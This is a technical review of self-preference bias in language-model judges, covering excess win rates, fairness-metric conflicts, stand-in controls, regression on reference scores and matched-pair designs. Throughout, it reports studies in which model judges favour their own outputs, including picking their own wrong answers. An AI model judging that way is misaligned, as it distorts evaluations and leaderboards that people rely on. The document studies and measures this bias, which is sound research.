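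An excess win rate for models from 2026 can be derived from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, in which eight judges each ranked eight answers to each of 620 clinical questions. The excess win rate is the number of places by which a judge ranked its own answer above the average rank the other judges gave it, divided by seven, because each place gained means beating one more of the seven competing answers.

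| Judge | Self-win rate | Win rate according to the other judges | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% | 13.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.6 |

The average excess across all eight judges was 1.22 places, or about 17 points. Part of this comes from the method, because an outside judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If all eight judges were equally biased, this would account for an eighth of the measured excess. The reference is a panel of models, as it was for Chen and colleagues, and this study's physician review was still incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol's excess of 42 points is still far too large for the method to explain, and the model ranks its competitors' answers capably, so its choices are unlikely to be random.

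### Why a judge can rarely satisfy both criteria

Suppose that an evaluator is right equally often whoever wrote the better output, and call this rate a. Then L = a and U = 1 − a, so the quality-conditioned gap is zero. The evaluator's self-win rate is

w = πa + (1 − π)(1 − a),

and its selection-rate gap is

2w − 1 = 4πa − 2π − 2a + 1 = (2π − 1)(2a − 1).

This product is zero only if each source has the better output equally often (π = ½) or the evaluator picks the better output half the time (a = ½). In every other case, an evaluator that satisfies equal opportunity violates statistical parity. The fair judge that wrote well had π = 0.8 and a = 0.9, so the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which matches the 48-point gap found earlier.

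*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* proves the general version. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, its selection rates are equal only when

(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0,

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' base rates, TPR is the rate at which it accepts deserving cases and FPR the rate at which it accepts undeserving ones. For pairs, the base rates are 1 − π and π, TPR is a and FPR is 1 − a.

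The study illustrates the conflict with an imaginary bank. A third of the experienced workers who apply for a mortgage would repay it on time, but only a tenth of the young workers would. If the bank accepts 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in both groups, it accepts 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. It could accept 30% of each group while still accepting 70% of those who would repay, but it would then accept 10% of the experienced workers who would default and 26% of the young ones. The bank can satisfy both criteria by accepting 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, but this defeats the purpose of screening.

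Making an evaluator pick its own output half the time can also bias it against itself. Suppose its own output is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and it is adjusted to pick its own output in exactly 50. It must then reject its own better output in at least 30 pairs. If it makes no other errors, it picks its own output in 50 of the 80 pairs where that output is better, and the other output in all 20 pairs where the other is better. Its quality-conditioned gap is therefore 0.625 − 1 = −0.375, a considerable bias against itself.

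An even-handed evaluator doesn't generally have an excess win rate of zero either. With L = a and U = 1 − a, the excess is

w − π = (1 − a)(1 − 2π).

An even-handed evaluator's excess is zero only if it never errs or π is one half. Otherwise, random errors pull its self-win rate toward one half, which makes the excess positive if it writes badly and negative if it writes well. Small models therefore tend to look biased on this measure, while strong models tend to look fair.

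In Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 picked its own answers slightly more often than people did, an excess of 0.02. That figure should be compared with the excess expected from an even-handed judge, not with zero. An even-handed judge with the same 88% accuracy and the same base rate would have had an excess of 0.12 × (1 − 1.75) = −0.09. It would have picked GPT-4's answers in about 79% of pairs, nine percentage points less often than people did.

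### What the labels have to provide

Measuring the quality-conditioned gap requires labels that track quality and whose errors are unrelated to authorship. Labels that favour one source's style can make a fair evaluator look biased or hide a real bias. Labels that a program can check come closest to meeting both conditions.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two such sources: instructions like "no commas" from IFEval, and pass-or-fail code tests from LiveCodeBench. Twelve models judged one requirement at a time. Because the judges did not have to choose between two outputs, their rates of undeserved and deserved passes could vary independently. Pombal and colleagues concentrated on undeserved passes, counting how many of the requirements that an output failed were marked as met by the judge. They then divided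 the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for models from other families, so that a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On the code tests, eight of the twelve judges had ratios reliably above 1. The highest was GPT-5's, at 20. A ratio this large can be hard to interpret, because error rates of 40% and 2% give the same ratio as 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code tests overall, so its error rate for other models' failures was presumably very low. On the instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two reliably so.

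GPT-5's ratio on the instructions was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with strong self-preference or with the opposite. The interval is probably this wide because a strong model breaks few such instructions, which leaves few undeserved passes to count. Every quality-conditioned comparison has this problem, because the better a model writes, the fewer cases there are in which it ought to lose. In one experiment that Roytburg and colleagues reran, Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 mathematics answers that were worse than a rival's. It preferred its own 54.1% of the time, but with so few cases the standard error could be as high as 11 points. For a model that beats its rival on every question, the quality-conditioned gap is undefined.

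A label that records only which output won also doesn't record the margin. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, someone asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo listed some. GPT-4 did too, but first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. Both answers were good, yet this pair counts as much as one in which the losing answer was nonsense. If a model's wins are mostly clear and its defeats mostly narrow, even an impartial evaluator will make more errors on the defeats, and the gap will be positive.

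Matching outputs on a finer scale avoids some of this. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. They kept only pairs whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. For such pairs, π should be close to one half, where statistical parity and equal opportunity no longer conflict. They then measured how often each model picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

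Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. The pairs were matched within a window of 0.25 points, but the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the *same* answer, so some of the pairs that Yang and colleagues treated as equal probably differed in quality.

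## Telling favouritism from ordinary evaluator error

Even with perfect quality labels, an impartial judge can have a positive quality-conditioned gap if its own outputs win by wide margins in quality and lose by narrow ones. This is usually true of a judge that writes better than its rivals, and the gap can be large.

### An unbiased judge with a gap of 0.16

Let D be the quality of the judge's own output minus the quality of the other output. Suppose D is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the judge's own output is usually better. The judge estimates D as D + E, where the error E is independent of D and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It picks the output it rates higher, regardless of who wrote it, so it picks its own whenever D + E is positive.

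Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The judge's own output is better in 84.1% of pairs (π = Φ(1)). The perceived difference D + E has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, so the judge picks its own output in 76.0% of pairs (w = Φ(1/√2)). Its excess win rate is therefore −0.08.

The quality-conditioned gap also requires the share of pairs in which D and D + E are both positive. With these values, that share is ½[Φ(1) + Φ(1/√2)²], or 71.0%. The judge's own output is better in 84.1% of pairs, so the judge is right in 71.0/84.1, or about 84%, of those. It also picks its own output in another 5.1% of pairs, where that output is worse. Its output is worse in 15.9% of pairs, so it is wrong in about 32% of these and right in 68%. The gap is 0.84 − 0.68 = 0.16, even though the judge is unbiased.

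Pairs in which the judge's own output is worse are harder to judge because more of them have narrow margins. The judge's output trails by an average of 0.53 units in these pairs, compared with an average lead of 1.29 units when it is better. At any given margin, the judge is equally accurate whichever output is better, with a 69% chance of being right at a margin of 0.5 and a 93% chance at 1.5.

The better the judge writes, the larger the gap becomes. This table varies the average lead and keeps everything else the same.

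| Average lead of own output | Own output is better | Right when own is better | Right when own is worse | Gap | Excess win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 79% | 71% | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 64% | 0.30 | −0.06 |

If the judge writes worse than its rival by the same amounts, the gap and the excess both change sign. So in this model ordinary error always moves the two measures in opposite directions, and it can't by itself explain a judge for which both are positive. This rule depends on the bell curve, however. A model that wins by large margins and loses by very small ones could have a positive gap and excess without any bias.

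More generally, if an unbiased judge's errors are as likely to favour one output as the other, its illegitimate self-preference rate should be at most 50%. Such a judge is never more likely to be wrong than right, even on close calls, so it should pick its own output no more than half the time when that output is worse. GPT-4's rate in Chatbot Arena was 57.6%, slightly above that limit. However, the limit assumes perfect labels, and the votes of website visitors are far from perfect.

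### Infra-marginality in research on discrimination

Researchers who study discrimination have long known of this problem, which they call infra-marginality. It affects the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares how often decisions about different groups turn out to be right. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), the test has become one of the most popular ways of detecting discrimination.

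*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example about police searches. Suppose that each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They then find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test, which compares these rates, would wrongly suggest that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence. Drivers close to the 10% threshold would reveal the officers' standard, but everyone they search is far above it.

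The same figures can even result from opposite biases. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which officers search red drivers more often than blue ones (71% against 64%) and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches (39% against 44%). The officers need less suspicion to search red drivers in one situation and blue drivers in the other.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the argument to error rates. If the distribution of risk differs between groups, a decision-maker who applies one threshold to everyone will generally have different error rates for each group. In pairwise judging, one output's lead in quality is the other's deficit, so the two outputs' distributions are mirror images. They are identical only if the judge's own output leads by any given amount as often as it trails by that amount.

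For a judge, the threshold is how much better the rival's output must look before the judge picks it. An unbiased judge has a threshold of zero. Simoiu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate thresholds directly, along with the distributions of risk, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They could separate thresholds from risk only by assuming that the risk distributions followed a common pattern across 100 police departments. A similar test for judges might use many rivals of different strengths in place of the departments, but it would need an equally strong assumption.

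### A judge that relies on its track record

Suppose now that the judge can recognize its own output and take into account that its outputs are better than this rival's by one unit on average. When two outputs look about equal, its own is probably the better one. The most accurate rule in the worked example is to average the perceived lead with the expected lead, so the judge picks its own output unless the rival's looks better by more than one unit.

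| Judge | Right when own is better | Right when own is worse | Gap | Excess win rate | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores authorship | 84% | 68% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 82% |
| Uses its track record | 97% | 33% | 0.64 | +0.08 | 87% |

Using the track record makes the judge more accurate overall and quadruples its gap. GPT-4, measured against the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors, falls between these two judges, with 94% and 42% in the first two columns.

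Economists would call this statistical discrimination, the use of group membership to make better decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of insurers who charge men more because men have more accidents. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker gives up some benefit to avoid dealing with a group. They also argue that ignoring group membership can be unfair. In many jurisdictions, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the risk women pose.

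That defence is weaker for a judge that compares outputs. A court needs the best available prediction about a defendant, but a leaderboard is meant to show which model writes better. A judge that assumes the answer partly defeats that purpose, and in this example the rival loses two thirds of the comparisons it should win. The judge may also have built its track record against weaker rivals. Relying on a track record to rank models should therefore count as self-preference, even if it makes individual verdicts more accurate. A similar rule applies to police searches. Simoiu and colleagues note that American officers may not use race to decide whom to search, except in narrow circumstances such as when they have a specific description of a suspect, even if using it would make searches more efficient.

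### Judges that repeat their own mistakes

Both invented judges make errors unrelated to their own answers, but real judges may repeat their mistakes. A model that miscalculates when answering a question may make the same error when marking answers to it. It will then prefer any answer that matches its wrong result, including its own, so the repeated error looks like favouritism.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues examined such cases on three tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming problems (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Judges saw each pair in both orders, without the models'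 names, and could declare a tie.

Models that solved more problems were better judges when exactly one of the two answers was correct. They also picked their own answers more often.

| Correlation with a model's accuracy at the task | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as a judge | 0.795 | 0.708 | 0.899 |
| How often it picked its own answer | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.771 |

Reporting these correlations to three decimals overstates their precision. With eleven independent models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.95. The uncertainty is probably greater here because the eleven models come from only three families.

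Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues argue that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified. They support this with a "legitimate self-preference ratio", the share of a judge's self-choices that are correct, which was about 95% to 97% for the strongest judges on MATH500. This differs from the legitimate self-preference rate L, which is the share of a judge's correct answers that it picks. In the first invented table, 108 of the judge's 140 self-choices were correct, a ratio of 77%, while L was 90%.

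In the notation used here, their ratio is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)U),

which depends heavily on the base rate π. A judge that always picks itself, without reading anything, has a ratio equal to π. Against Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer every time that answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Even so, 98.6% of its self-choices were correct, because it was so rarely wrong when the small model was right. The ratio is in effect an outcome test, and a high value mainly shows that the judge writes well.

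The study's other measure, the "harmful self-preference propensity", is the illegitimate rate U, with ties counted as the model not picking itself. It tended to rise with a model's ability, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model overall, had rates of 86% on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues see this as a safety problem, because more capable models seem more confident in their own answers even when those answers are wrong.

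Even an unbiased judge would pick its own worse output more often as its writing ability increases, because its defeats would be narrower. In the table of average leads, it does so 25% of the time if it writes as well as its rival and 36% if it leads by two units. Narrow defeats alone cannot push the rate above 50%, but repeated mistakes can. A judge that solves each problem again and picks the answer that matches its solution will choose its own wrong answer nearly every time. It would also choose another model's answer containing the same mistake, so its choice need not depend on who wrote the answer.

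The 86% is also a poor measure of how often Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers, because it averages the rates against seven rivals with equal weight. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral-Small and 100% against each of the other five. The 100% rates are probably each based on very few cases, because weak models seldom solve a problem that a much stronger one gets wrong.

### Testing the judge on somebody else's wrong answer

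A judge that errs for reasons unrelated to authorship should make the same error when another model wrote the losing answer. Roytburg and colleagues based a control on this idea, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, which they apply to each judge and rival.

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer lost to the rival's, according to the quality labels.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
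3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival's answer. These are the stand-ins.
4. Replace the judge's answer with a stand-in's, keep the question and the rival's answer the same, and record the probability that the judge votes for the stand-in. If there are several stand-ins, average the results.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

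A positive average means the judge votes for its own losing answers more often than for other models' losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues use a paired t-test to check whether chance could explain the difference.

The quality-conditioned gap also uses a baseline of how often the judge errs against itself, but those errors occur in different pairs, which may be easier to judge. The stand-in control instead uses the judge's errors in favour of other models on the *same* questions, so a question that is hard to mark affects both error rates in the subtraction.

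Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The selected results below include AlpacaEval and XSum, a dataset of news articles to summarize. The percentages are average vote probabilities.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for stand-in's losing answer | Difference, in points | Own losing answers |
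|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

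Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model with an excess win rate of 41.7 points, picks a losing answer half the time, whether it or another model wrote that answer. This confirms that it chooses roughly at random.

On MATH500, seven of the eleven judges voted for their own losing answers no more often than for the stand-ins', and only two voted for their own significantly more often. On MMLU, seven of the eleven voted for their own significantly more often. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the judges may respond to styles of persuasion they acquired in training, but the researchers did not test this.

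The control also changes which judges look worst, because a judge with a low error rate can still have a comparatively strong preference for its own answers. On the programming problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own losing answers 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates. It voted for the stand-ins' losing answers 10.3 percentage points less often, the largest difference of any judge.

Many of these results rest on small samples. The three checkable tasks provide fewer than 3,000 losing answers, spread over 33 combinations of judge and task. Qwen2.5-72B has only 50 losing answers on MMLU and 45 on MBPP+. Its MATH500 difference ranged from 5 to 39 points depending on the rival. The same wrong answer can also appear in comparisons with several rivals, but the t-test treats each comparison as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

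Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judges' uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when a vote is split evenly between two answers and zero when it is certain. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers were about as undecided about the stand-ins' (a correlation of 0.85). They take this as a sign that self-preference does not drive the uncertainty. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because entropy doesn't show which answer a judge prefers. If a judge gives its own answer 70% of the vote in one comparison and a stand-in's answer 30% in another, the entropy is the same in both.

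### What the 89.6%, 51% and 10.4% figures count

The best-known result of this work is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. The figure appears to be an average of relative reductions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's rate on AlpacaEval falls from 39.1% to a difference of 6.8 points, a reduction of 82.6%. Averaging the 50 published reductions for tasks other than news summaries gives 89.5%. This average includes the full value of reductions above 100%, which occur when the difference is negative.

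The 10.4% is 100% minus 89.6%. The 51% is a separate figure, the share of results that stay statistically significant under the control. In the main set, 28 of 54 results stay significant. If no judge favoured itself, chance alone would produce about three, so most of the 28 probably reflect a real difference of some kind.

Roytburg and colleagues describe the figures differently in other versions. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they apply the 51% to "examples" and say that these cover 89.6% of the total "probability mass" of self-preference. In a summary for general readers, they say that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The published results don't support this last version, because if it were right, only five or six of the 54 results would have survived the control, but 28 did.

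The average votes are easier to interpret. Across the same 50 results, judges gave their own losing answers 38.8% of the vote on average and the stand-ins' losing answers 34.0%. The 4.8-point difference is small, but it averages over judges that differ greatly.

The starting figure of 38.8% is the raw rate at which judges pick their own losing answers, and not all of those errors should be attributed to bias. A judge that chose at random would start at 50%, and the control would remove all of it. The result therefore does not show that 90% of self-preference *bias* is an illusion. Chae and colleagues cite it as attributing roughly 90% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty, which is accurate only if "measured self-preference" means that raw rate.

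Averages can also hide judges with opposite biases. When Chae and colleagues allowed self-preference to vary among their ten judges, the average did not differ significantly from zero on any of their criteria. But the individual values had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, so some judges may well have been biased towards their own outputs and others against them.

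### Are the stand-ins' answers equally bad?

The control matches answers only by outcome. The judge's answer and the stand-in's both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Unequal margins can therefore still affect the comparison that was meant to remove this problem.

In the worked example, suppose that the judge's outputs lead the rival's by one unit on average, while the stand-in writes only as well as the rival. When the stand-in loses, it loses by an average of 0.80 units, while the judge loses by 0.53. An unbiased judge will then pick 32% of its own losing outputs and 25% of the stand-in's, so the control will show a self-preference of seven percentage points. If the stand-in instead leads the rival by two units, the control will show about −4.5 points. These errors shrink if each question is equally hard for every model.

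Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the overall win rates of judges and their stand-ins. This shows that the stand-ins were generally similar to the judges in ability, but not that they failed by similar margins. A more direct check used only the two stand-ins whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. Qwen2.5-32B's fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error as large as the remaining difference.

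Roytburg and colleagues say the results of this check point in the same direction as the main ones. That is true of these two judges, but the size of the reductions is a concern. The stand-ins are mostly weaker than the strongest judges in a pool and mostly stronger than the weakest. Unequal margins would then produce positive differences for large models and negative ones for small models. This is roughly the pattern on MATH500 and MMLU, so some of the apparent self-preference of large models may still be ordinary error.

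The same problem affects the result for GPT-4. Its stand-ins for news summaries were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 supplied the quality labels. GPT-4 may have chosen the stand-ins' losing summaries more often than its own because the stand-ins' were better. The difference of −22.8 points is therefore no reason to think that GPT-4 is biased against itself, and it could hide some favouritism.

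Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether repeated mistakes could explain the preference. They kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so the two answers differed only in their reasoning. A judge that looks only for the result it would have reached should treat them alike. Most judges showed no preference for their own version or preferred the stand-in's, but three of the largest still preferred their own: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.5 points or less. This is some of the best evidence in the study for a preference that goes beyond error, because neither the question nor the final answer can explain it, although the quality of the reasoning still might.

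### Does the control remove real bias?

Self-preference also includes favouring text that resembles one's own. If a stand-in writes like the judge, a judge that prefers that style will favour the stand-in's answer as well as its own, and the subtraction will remove this bias along with the error. A consistent preference for familiar writing could then go undetected.

Models from the same family are the most likely to write alike. When Roytburg and colleagues excluded them as stand-ins, the average difference rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 points, so family resemblance does not seem to hide much self-preference. The check cannot rule out a preference for features common to most language models, because all the stand-ins are language models too. If a judge generally prefers machine-written summaries to human ones, it will vote more often for both its own summaries and the stand-ins', and the control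 will not detect the preference. The control can show whether a judge favours itself over other models, but testing for favouritism toward machine-written text also requires comparisons with human-written text.

The control also does not remove an effect that some would call legitimate. A judge that recognizes its own answer and relies on its own track record will vote for that answer more often than for a stand-in's. A positive difference therefore combines this statistical discrimination with plain favouritism.

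Comparing how two models respond to the same text avoids the need to find equally bad answers. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) compared a model revising a draft it had just written with a fresh model given the same draft. Both had to accept or reject corrections known to be good. Over 85 comparisons in four model families, models that had written the draft rejected these corrections 5.1 percentage points less often than fresh models did (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7). This is evidence against a strong preference for one's own drafts, at least when the instructions are easy to check. But the experiment could not exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and accepting a correction is a different task from choosing between two complete answers.

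### The disputed effect of reasoning before judging

One proposed remedy is to have the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tried this with five of their judges. They also tested five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason at length, each built on a similar base. The table shows how often judges picked their own wrong answers in three of the fifteen combinations of judge and task.

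| Base model and task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |

The rate fell at both steps in all fifteen combinations. The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is more reliable because it uses the same models. The long-reasoning judges are different models that wrote their own answers, so they also failed on different questions.

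If reasoning lowers judges' rate of undeserved self-choices, they have become more accurate about their own failures, but they may not favour themselves less, since reasoning might also reduce their errors about other models' answers. Roytburg and colleagues used stand-ins to test whether reasoning reduces favouritism and found the benefit inconsistent. On MATH500, reasoning increased the difference between own and stand-in answers from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B.

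They also report that self-preference on MMLU generally rose with reasoning. The raw rate at which judges voted for their own wrong answers did rise for four of the five judges. But the measure they recommend, the difference from the stand-ins, fell for all five, including from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the three tasks, it fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task. Their results are therefore more favourable to reasoning than their conclusion, although the samples are hard to compare. For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, the result is based on 70 losing answers without reasoning and 785 with it.

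## Ways of holding quality equal when there is no answer key

The stand-in control works only if researchers know which answers lost. A program can determine this for mathematics or code, but much of what language models judge, such as advice, summaries and essays, has no answer key. Researchers must then measure quality using people's ratings, other models' scores, or a checklist of small requirements, and their choice affects which kinds of favouritism they can detect.

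### Regression on reference scores

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues at Amazon Web Services predict the score a judge gives an answer from the score that human raters gave it. If the judge's own answers receive more than this prediction, they count the excess as self-bias. With R for the human reference score, their equation is

judge's score = α + δ + βR + γ·own + λ·family + η + ε.

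- α is a constant shared by all scores.
- δ is the judge's leniency, the amount by which it scores everything higher or lower.
- β is the judge's sensitivity to quality, the amount its score rises when R rises by one.
- γ is the self-bias. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if not.
- λ is the family bias. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer. It is 0 for the judge's own answers, so γ and λ do not overlap.
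- η is a constant for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness, and ε is the remaining error.

Each judge has its own δ, β and γ, and each family has its own λ.

One of the paper's simulations has β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, with the other terms at zero. An answer with a reference score of 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. Average scores can hide or exaggerate this 0.25 bias. If the judge's answers average 0.3 and its rivals' average 0.6, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48, so it looks fair. If the judge's answers average 0.6 and its rivals' average 0.3, it gives them 0.73 and 0.24, and the gap is almost twice the bias.

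Some earlier studies compared a judge's scores for its own answers directly with people's scores. A judge that scores every model 0.1 higher than people do would then seem to favour itself by 0.1. The regression avoids this because it estimates the judge's leniency from its scores for unrelated models.

Sensitivity matters for a similar reason. In the simulation, the judge's own answers average 0.6 and its rivals' average 0.3. The judge scores its own answers 0.13 above the reference and its rivals' 0.06 below it. The difference of 0.19 understates the true bias of 0.25, because this judge spreads its scores less widely than people do. If the two averages are reversed, the same calculation gives 0.31, which overstates the bias.

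### Small biases in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used 596 prompts, a mixture of questions and texts to summarize. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families answered all of them in November 2024, and each model then scored all 5,364 answers. Three trained human raters also scored every answer for completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The average of their ratings was the reference score.

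GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B was biased against itself. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores differ by about the same amount, so the bias could change which of them ranks higher.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves after several checks. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a term for length, allowed a curved relation between the judge's scores and the reference, and removed the weakest models. They also replaced the human ratings with scores from one family of models, after dropping that family's own answers and judgments. In an older dataset with ratings from crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 also favoured themselves.

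The result for Llama 3 8B is less secure. Its bias against itself was strongest for faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between the models and their agreement was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. If Llama's low scores reflected real lapses in its own outputs that the raters missed, the regression would count accurate scoring as bias. More generally, errors in the reference scores can distort γ, as the next section explains.

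The published 90% confidence intervals may be too narrow for all nine judges, because they allow for uneven noise but not for the likelihood that six scores of the same answer share errors.

The regression also assumes that, apart from self-bias, model judges and people reward the same qualities. Suppose every model judge, but no human rater, gives higher scores for the way GPT-4o lays out its answers. GPT-4o will then score its own answers higher than the human ratings predict, and the regression will count this as self-bias even though the other judges also score those answers higher.

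### Letting the other judges supply the quality

Replacing the human scores with a term for each source solves that problem. The term measures how highly all the judges rate a source's outputs, so a judge shows self-bias only if it rates its own outputs higher than its leniency and the other judges' ratings would predict. This extends the crossed design from two models to many.

Chae and colleagues used such a regression to reach their near-zero estimate for the selections of story elements. The estimate excludes the two judges that scored nearly everything alike. Some of the raw gaps were large, with GPT-5.5 scoring its own selections 0.86 points higher than the others and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring its own 0.51 points higher. After the adjustment, the only significant effect was for originality, where judges scored their own selections 0.13 points lower.

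The drawback is that any taste the judges share now counts as quality. If all ten models overrate the sort of story that GPT-5.5 favours, GPT-5.5's selections will look good in the regression. Human ratings could expose that error, but then the regression would again depend on the judges and the raters having the same tastes.

### Pairs of nearly equal quality

To avoid modelling how judges use a scale, Yang and colleagues compared only answers with similar scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and the average scores of the answers compared had to be within 0.25 points of each other. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human raters.

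A judge that chooses at random will look impartial on such pairs, so Yang and colleagues first tested each model on 100 pairs in which one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the higher-scoring answer at least 80% of the time.

Self-preference is then the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in both presentation orders, minus the baseline rate for a designated answer when other models wrote both answers. The baseline is needed because many verdicts change with the order, so few judges often pick the same answer twice. The table shows the thirteen judges that passed the competence test.

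| Judge | Right on clear cases | Picked own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 85% | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 85% | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86% | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
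| Grok 4 Fast | 85% | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
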